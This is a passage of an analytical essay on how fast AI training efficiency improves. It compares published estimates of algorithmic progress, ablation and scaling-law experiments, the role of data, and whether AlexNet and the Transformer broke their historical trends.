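| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2–40 |
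| Scher, overall judgement | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5-fold | 1.5–7.5 |

(The ranges are not all the same kind of interval. Ho's and Scher's are 80% intervals, for example, and most of the others are 90% or 95%.)

These differences matter in practice. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in computing needed. If a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations to train today, in three years it would take about 4 × 10^24 at the lower rate and 5 × 10^20 at the higher one. A rule that applies only to very large training runs might still work for a while at the lower rate, but would probably be useless at the higher one.

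### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly the computing needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much better the best models can get with the same amount of computing. There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster.

Developers can use an existing model to train another with less compute, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that took. Distillation helps much less with building a model better than any that exists. A developer trying to match an existing result also knows that it is possible, and may know roughly how the first developer achieved it.

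Catch-up figures can also reflect one developer's inefficiency rather than progress in the field's methods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Ho's survey treats such figures as obvious outliers.

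Frontier progress is harder to measure because nobody has trained a gigantic model with 2012 methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from small ones. Frontier progress also matters most to the question of sudden jumps, and a catch-up rate of 20-fold or 60-fold a year is weak evidence about frontier progress.

### The missing post-training

Most of these estimates also handle post-training badly. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded it in 2024. The later estimates use the scores of finished models, so they include some of the benefits of post-training, but their compute figures usually cover only pre-training. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training.

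Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though Grok 4 used a lot. If post-training's share grows, counting only pre-training will understate the compute used to train newer models. Reasoning models can also look efficient to train partly because they use more compute each time they answer.

There is no good estimate of the yearly gain from post-training alone. Anthropic once suggested 3-fold, without giving its reasoning. If that were right, and it multiplied a similar gain from pre-training, the total would be 9-fold a year, close to Ho's guess. This is weak evidence for any particular number, but it suggests why estimates limited to pre-training are lower.

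### Laboratories with better methods

The augmented scaling law treats all models published on the same date as having equally good methods. But some laboratories are ahead of others, and the quality of their methods may affect how much data and compute they choose to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction.

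If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It could overestimate progress if a laboratory with excellent methods uses less data because it is already ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He warns against taking the exact figures too seriously.

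His evidence on which case applies is suggestive at best. Experiments that change the amount of data while holding the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04. The growth rate of data efficiency is β_year divided by β, so using the experimental value would make it about one-ninth as large. With Ho and colleagues' β_year of 0.036, data would become about 10% more effective each year instead of about 2.5 times as effective.

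That would mean progress was ordinary rather than very fast. But the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, as Whitfill acknowledges. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and thought it might come from the sizes of the models in their data. Most of those models fall in a range where the competing scaling laws look similar.

In his survey, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. He still thinks progress is probably several-fold a year, because several approaches and some direct comparisons point that way. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge. He calculates that this implies progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

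Most of the approaches rely on the same kind of data about released models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate partly avoids this problem because it measures the effect of compute within families of models that share their methods, but it has only three such families. The best remedy would be experiments that vary compute and methods separately.

### Smooth trends from uneven progress

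The yearly rates above are not evidence that progress was smooth. In the augmented scaling law, g_N and g_D are constants, so efficiency has to grow at the same exponential rate throughout. The fit would produce a smooth trend even if all the improvement had come from a few sudden steps.

Someone who saw only the growth rate and how well a straight line fit the data could easily mistake sudden progress for gradual progress. Suppose someone measures efficiency once a year for ten years. It stays flat for the first five measurements, rises a thousandfold before the sixth, and then stays flat again. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of efficiency gives growth of 2.8-fold a year, the same as the headline figure for language models, and accounts for 76% of the variation. If efficiency instead rises in three tenfold steps, three years apart, the line gives 2.2-fold a year and accounts for 94%.

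The single step would be visible in the residuals, which are the gaps between the measurements and the fitted line. Efficiency would be about one-nineteenth of the line's value just before the jump and about 19 times the line's value a year later. Real data are much noisier. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity, a measure of error calculated from the loss, by about 10%. A sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would therefore lower it by about 20%. Differences in how much preceding text models can use and in how researchers test them could hide a step of that size.

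Ho and colleagues checked whether the pace had changed by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that their data might not reveal a smaller one. The test also wasn't designed to find a one-off jump. Versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time predicted the data about as well as the preferred one.

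Newer data still don't clearly show whether progress has been sudden or smooth. Ho, Denain and colleagues built a test for sudden accelerations in capability, but it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. For recent models, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a one-off jump followed by a faster trend, but several smooth curves fit the same scores well.

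Direct comparisons are more informative because they don't assume any particular shape. Here are the networks that successively set the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy most cheaply, as Hernandez and Brown measured them:

| Network | Year | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | – |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
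| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

The 16-month halving time is an average over five steps of quite different sizes. GoogLeNet's gain was worth 2.8 years of progress at the average rate and arrived about two years after AlexNet, so it was less than a year ahead of trend. None of the other networks tested beat it until 2017. No step in this record comes close to a ten-year discontinuity, but the record covers only one modest target in one field and begins after AlexNet's own advance.

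*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress with the "Solow residual", the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. Researchers likewise attribute to better methods whatever improvement extra compute doesn't explain. When an innovation's benefit depends on scale, part of that remainder depends on how quickly compute grew, so the fitted rate doesn't measure better methods alone.

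Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did. If compute stays at 10^18 operations, the same innovations give only a 155-fold gain. These gains work out to about 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year, respectively.

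## Do the gains come from many small improvements or a few large ones?

Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain in efficiency could have come from 38 improvements of 1.3-fold each or from two of about 150-fold each. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires measuring individual improvements, and Gundlach and colleagues have probably made the most thorough public attempt.

Their figures have changed since the first version of their paper, which put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold. The current version puts it at about 3,360-fold. (The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, still gives the older figure. Forethought's calculations also use the first version.)

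### Removing one component at a time

The ablation experiments used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After swapping in each older component, the researchers retuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). They set the target loss at 5.3, which is equivalent to picking the next word from about 200 equally likely options. They chose this easy target because every version could reach it.

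| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Adapts the size of each parameter's training steps | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the network where each word is in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Changes how each layer transforms its signals | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies the rescaling | 1.09 |
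| Cosine schedule | Lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve | Under 1.05 |

None of these doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement tend to report much larger gains than papers that test it later.

The gains also overlap. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

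A likely reason is that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did alongside other components of its time. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Multiplying the gains from a list of papers will therefore probably overestimate the total.

The exact numbers depend on how they are estimated. They come from curves fitted to many training runs, and individual runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

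Some improvements are hard to test in such a small network, so the researchers used estimates from other work: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. That brings the total to 76-fold, still about 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

### Gains that grow with compute

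An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A Transformer can look back at the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. They trained all the models on the same web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute.

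The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the components that differ between them save a similar factor of compute at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

No single number can describe a gain like that, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). Setting the two scaling laws equal gives

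f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_new) × C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

where A and a are the constants in each method's scaling law. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, f grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time C increases tenfold.

The other large scale-dependent change they identify corrected a mistake. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that size and text should grow at roughly the same rate.

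With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, at 10^23 operations the older recipe (often called Kaplan scaling) gives a model with about 220 billion parameters, trained on 75 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The Chinchilla recipe gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

The mistake wasted very little compute at around 10^20 operations. At the compute budgets of 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, correcting it made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient. By the same formula, a developer still following the old advice at 10^26 operations would waste more than 99% of the compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that the correction was delayed because the mistake hardly mattered until training runs were huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

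Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues divide the total gain like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements assumed not to depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

That averages 2.1-fold a year and leaves a 6.5-fold gap between this total and Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, untested improvements and errors in the exponents could all contribute to the gap.

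The paper's totals seem to use the more common definition of a gain, which fixes the new model's compute instead of the old one's. In the paper, the two scale-dependent changes together give a 1,309-fold gain. The published fits give a gain of about 1,400-fold if the Transformer gets the 2023 compute budget, but only about 230-fold if the LSTM does.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

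Two invented scaling laws show how a single change of method can produce years of apparent progress. Let C be compute in units of 10^18 operations. With the old method, the loss above E is C^(−0.06), and with the new method it is C^(−0.09). The methods are equally good when C is 1. To find the gain, set the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/f(C):

C^(−0.06) = (C/f(C))^(−0.09), so f(C) = C^(1/3)

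Now suppose every developer switches to the new method in year 0. They never improve it again, but they quadruple their compute every year.

| Year | Compute used | Loss above E | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the year-0 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.78 | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.69 | 512 | 8 | 1 |
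| 4 | 256 | 0.61 | 4,096 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.54 | 32,768 | 32 | 1 |

Nobody has invented anything since year 0, but measured efficiency doubles every year when each year's model is compared with the old method. If developers had kept their compute at 1, the measured gain would also have stayed at 1.

The new method causes no jump when it arrives, because at that scale it is no better than the old one. If nobody had discovered it until year 5, it would have produced a sudden 32-fold gain. So whether a scale-dependent innovation looks sudden depends partly on how much compute people have when they find it.

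A long delay may be unlikely, though. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as compute grows. Even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at 2026 scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have found more methods that suit small training runs.

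The last two columns of the table give different rates of progress for the same models because they use different reference methods. Gundlach and colleagues describe a real example, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that grow along with the field's compute. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. A fast historical rate measured against an old method therefore doesn't imply that current methods are improving.

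It's less clear how much this explains Ho and colleagues' estimate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the data behind the estimate include models of many sizes from each period. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, a statistical fit should in principle find no progress. The commenter also acknowledged that compute and publication date rise together in those data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

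### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The argument that one design change accounts for most of the gain relies on a very long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions apply to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger. He still thinks the results are considerable evidence that the gains depend on scale, even though they weaken the usual interpretation of his own earlier estimate.

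Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the losses at 10^16 operations at their measured values, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponents, which also shifts the losses inside the measured range, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all these cases, so the ranking of the causes is much more robust than the size of the total.

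The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked some alternatives, including a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than their one-layer version at every size. They acknowledge that a more extensive search for good settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM outperforms Transformers given the same compute. That design wasn't available in 2012, so the result doesn't contradict the historical comparison, but it suggests that the disadvantage is specific to the old LSTM rather than shared by every network that reads text in sequence.

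On the other hand, the experiments could understate the Transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and using long texts is one of the Transformer's strengths. Earlier research on whether it has a better scaling exponent found a clear difference in speech recognition but little difference in translation.

The assumed constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts looks too low for recent designs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the gain grows with compute. It predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 operations for a network that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, it compared a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token with an ordinary model that has 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed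 slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold. That is probably too generous, because it would apply a recent, highly tuned design to 2023. But it does suggest that the category of scale-independent improvements is even smaller than the table implies.

Gains that grow with scale also aren't always large. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) improved the Transformer's scaling exponent by adding layers partway through training. The gain was 1.55-fold at 10^20 operations and 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7-fold at 10^25. The larger of the two trained models used eight times as much compute as any run in the original fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. Chen and colleagues say that constant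 gains are still more common than gains in the exponent.

Finally, the ablations leave out many newer methods. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen from recent Chinese models. Gundlach replied that the paper deliberately stops in mid-2023 because the estimate it was meant to explain stops there. The paper also leaves out post-training, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models brought a large gain of their own.

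### The case for data

None of these experiments varied the training data, and some researchers think better data explains most of the recent progress. They point out that model designs have changed little. Ho's best guess is that methods become 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, in 2019. But the two designs don't look different enough to explain that gain. Alibaba's Qwen3 also performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture.

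The data changed much more over this period. Early language models learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Developers now filter those pages heavily and add text written by other models and worked examples from paid experts. By August 2025, Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

Spending doesn't measure efficiency, and a model trained on thousands of exam-like questions may improve more on exams than on anything else. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from training data that more closely matches the test.

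An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the two causes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

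At 10^19 operations, the change from 2019 to 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain (about 1.5-fold a year), and the change in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (about 1.2-fold a year). The two improvements seemed largely independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

As with the retro Transformer, multiplying the separately measured compute gains overstates the combined gain. The researchers put the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44.

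These results conflict less with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than they seem to. The 2019 recipe already used a Transformer, and the researchers found the best balance between model size and amount of training text for every combination. The experiment therefore excludes both of the large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. It measures only six years of smaller changes to the model, and 3.7-fold is a plausible total for those.

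The experiment has other important limits:

- **Scale.** The largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest training runs in early 2026. Many changes to model design exist to keep very large runs stable, and a small run gets little benefit from them.
- **Choice of test.** A test of programming or long documents could favour different data. One newer collection, the Pile, did much worse than the 2019 data, perhaps because much of its content (such as patents and computer code) has little to do with the questions.
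- **Tuning.** The results depend on which recipe represents each year and on how well the researchers set its learning rate. They think the true uncertainty about the model gains is larger than their error bars.

The advantage of filtering data may also shrink as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents with randomly shuffled words.

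Filtering can still be useful today. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, no filtering might become the best choice at around 10^30 operations, about ten thousand times more than the largest runs of early 2026. But a 12-fold gain at 10^19 operations may not stay the same at 10^26. Filtering is only one way to improve data, and neither experiment tested expert-written examples or text from stronger models.

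Chen and colleagues' work offers some indirect evidence from a larger model. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. The new design accounts for a factor of about 1.8, judging by its advantage over their standard Transformer. The remaining factor of about 11 presumably comes from newer data and from improvements that the standard Transformer also had.

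Ho thinks that data and scale dependence both matter, but he isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers. In February 2026, he noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale dependence does.

### Frequent small gains and rare tenfold ones

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, sorts the improvements into five groups:

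- changes to the core learning method;
- techniques that let models handle longer texts;
- engineering that makes better use of particular chips;
- better data;
- changes such as reinforcement learning, which add abilities that are hard to express as efficiency.

For the first group, he credits the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction with large gains. He guesses that everything else since 2018 adds up to less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year. His first estimate was 3- to 5-fold, but he raised it after readers pointed out methods he had missed.

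As a rough check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, an open-source project that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

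Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a much faster stream of improvements in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He says that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers": frequently small ones of about 1.2 times, sometimes ones of about 2 times, and once in a while very large ones of about 10 times. He guessed that the combined gain had reached about 4-fold a year.

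Byrnes finds this hard to believe. Three tenfold gains alone would multiply to 1,000-fold, so with the smaller ones added, he thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000-fold over seven years. That is hundreds of times more than he allows for improvements to the core method beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla. Some readers objected that Amodei gave 4-fold as the current rate and may think earlier progress was slower. Byrnes doubts that this explains much of the difference.

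Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Amodei includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which affect cost but not the number of operations. Byrnes worries that this leads to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If engineers get it back to 60%, they have made a real 1.5-fold improvement, but someone who also counts all the new chips as extra compute would count the same gain twice.

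The gains from this kind of engineering are also limited, because no company can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. In figures that a commenter collected for training runs since 2019, the share used ranges from 30% to 55%, with no steady rise.

Companies may also know things that outsiders don't. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development? (2026)* separates methods that the whole field shares from those specific to one company. Among the smallest models to reach a fixed benchmark score, the two kinds of method contributed about equally to the fall in compute. Public recipes would not include the company-specific methods. However, Amodei gives no list of multipliers that anyone could check, and in the same essay he argues for export controls that would affect Anthropic's competitors.

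He doesn't say how often the large gains occur, so even if his description is right, we can't tell from it whether large or small gains matter more. Eight gains of 1.2 times would be enough for a 4-fold gain in a year, if they multiplied fully. One tenfold gain every 20 months would also be enough, without any small gains. One tenfold gain every five years would supply about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and smaller improvements would have to supply the rest.

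## Did AlexNet and the Transformer break the trends they entered?

Two of the most important inventions in modern AI, AlexNet and the Transformer, are public and well documented, unlike the multipliers that Amodei describes. AlexNet's win in a 2012 image-recognition contest led most image-recognition researchers to switch to neural networks. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 as a translation system. People who expect a single idea to transform AI often cite one or the other.

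### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labeled photographs. From 2010, researchers ran a yearly contest on part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The error rate is the share of test photographs that a program gets wrong after five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning error rates up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

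| Year | Winner | Error | Fall since the previous winner listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 37% (over two years) |

The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%. AlexNet's was almost ten points lower, while the next four teams were all within four points of each other.

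That jump looks obvious, but it is fairly small when measured in years of progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 the next year. At the old rate, that is 3.9 years of progress in one year, or about 3 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives 3 years for the raw error rate, but 4 years for its logarithm and 6 for its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two scales because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet falls short of the ten-year threshold on all three scales.

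This calculation has a weak baseline. The contest had run only twice before, so the trend is based on a single year's change. Even that is a little uncertain, because the organisers changed some of the categories in 2011 and again in 2012.

Other reasonable baselines give very different answers. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which suggests that the older methods had stalled. If the runner-up reflects the state of those methods in 2012, they had improved by only about 1 point a year since 2010. AlexNet would then be about 10 years ahead on the raw scale, 13 on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal scale.

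The Xerox team that won the ImageNet contest in 2011 had come second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%, so it had improved by 7.8 points in a year. By that standard, AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement in 2012 was not so extraordinary. The contest results show that AlexNet was far better than anything else entered that year, but they aren't a reliable measure of how many years ahead it was.

### What was new in AlexNet

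AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Its first layers respond to simple patterns, and later layers combine these into more complicated ones. The programs that won the contest in 2010 and 2011 instead measured features that researchers had designed, and learned only how to use them.

Convolutional networks were already old. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, traces them to work published in 1979 and 1989. Training them on graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, wasn't new either. Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* lists examples from 2006, 2009 and 2010.

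These networks had also started to set records and win contests. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported the best published results on three image benchmarks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. Later that year, a group of their networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%. According to Schmidhuber's survey, the error rate was twice as high for the human volunteers and six times as high for the best entry without a neural network.

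An even clearer warning came in February 2012, when *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported an error rate of 11.2% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories. The previous record was 18.5%. This 39% reduction was slightly larger than AlexNet's on ImageNet later that year. The paper also reported lowering the error on a set of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters from 10.0% to 6.5%.

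In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), Schmidhuber points out that his group's network had won four image-recognition contests before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. He calls AlexNet "similar". It used two techniques that his group's network lacked, but he traces them to work from 1973 and 1990 and thinks they were helpful but not necessary. He has an obvious interest in who gets the credit, but the 2011 and 2012 papers show that the basic approach was public and successful before AlexNet.

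AlexNet's contribution was mostly to combine these things at a larger scale. It had 60 million parameters and trained on over a million full photographs instead of small images of signs or digits. One of its two extra techniques, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network relies less on any one part. The dataset also mattered a great deal, and the full ImageNet collection had existed only since 2009. The 2012 result would have surprised someone who followed only the ImageNet contest, but the smaller benchmarks gave reason to expect networks to do well, though perhaps not this well.

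### The years after AlexNet

AlexNet seems to have started a faster trend. The winning error fell by an average of 39% a year from 2011 to 2015, compared with 9% in the year before. AlexNet's 36% reduction in 2012 was slightly below the 39% average, so it was typical of the faster trend.

This is better evidence than the size of the 2012 jump, because the classification data stayed the same from 2012. A trend break is still hard to establish with only one earlier interval, but the new pace continued for three more contests. Progress then slowed as the error approached zero, and the organisers ended the classification contest after 2017.

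Part of the new pace came from extra effort. In 2013, 24 teams entered the ImageNet competition, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. Nearly all of them now used convolutional networks. Nine of the 2013 teams beat AlexNet's score within a year of its win.

The contest also had harder tasks, where the effect was less uniform. In one, a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. The winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% with AlexNet, then to 30.0% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014. Another task, added in 2013, was to find every object of 200 kinds in each picture. The first winner combined hand-designed features with a convolutional network and scored 22.6% for precision. A year later, the best score was 43.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to better methods, because each source of extra training data added only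 about 1 to 4 points.

Comparisons with people also suggest quick progress over several years. In an informal test with five people, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that the median beginner got 19% of the pictures wrong. The better of two trained people in Russakovsky and colleagues' study got 5.1% wrong. AlexNet was the first program in the contest to beat the beginners, and ResNet beat the trained person three years later.

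The task score jumped in 2012, although the main ideas had been around for years. The wider field of computer vision improved over the next two or three years, as many teams adopted and extended the method. None of these results measured ability outside vision. AlexNet also drew researchers in other areas to neural networks, but that influence took years to produce better systems.

### Attention before the Transformer

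The first successful neural translation programs, in 2014, used a recurrent network such as an LSTM to read the whole sentence and compress it into a single summary. They translated long sentences less well because the summary had limited room. Later that year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets the network go back to all the original words and give more weight to those that matter for the word it is producing.

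In the Transformer's version, the network calculates three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the word needs from other words. The network compares it with every word's key, and a close match gives a high score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the values:

attention = softmax(Q·Kᵀ ÷ √d) · V

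Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from getting too large. The softmax function turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If three words have final scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The result is mostly the first word's value, with a little of the other two.

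By 2017, most leading translation systems used attention, but nearly always on top of a recurrent network. Researchers had also tried self-attention, in which the words of one text attend to each other, for summarising and reading comprehension. A few systems had replaced recurrence with convolutions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a translation system that relied on attention alone to relate words to each other.

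The main advantage was speed. A recurrent network reads a 50-word sentence in 50 steps, and each step can't start until the previous one finishes. Self-attention compares all the words at once, which suits graphics chips. It also needs fewer operations on short texts, though it needs more on very long ones. For n words, a self-attention layer takes roughly n²·d operations and a recurrent layer takes n·d², where d here is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word. With 50 words and a d of 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations.

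### The first translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on two standard sets of translations from English. The scores below are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of human translations. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | German score | French score | Compute for German (FLOP) | Compute for French (FLOP) |
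|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google's 2016 system) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
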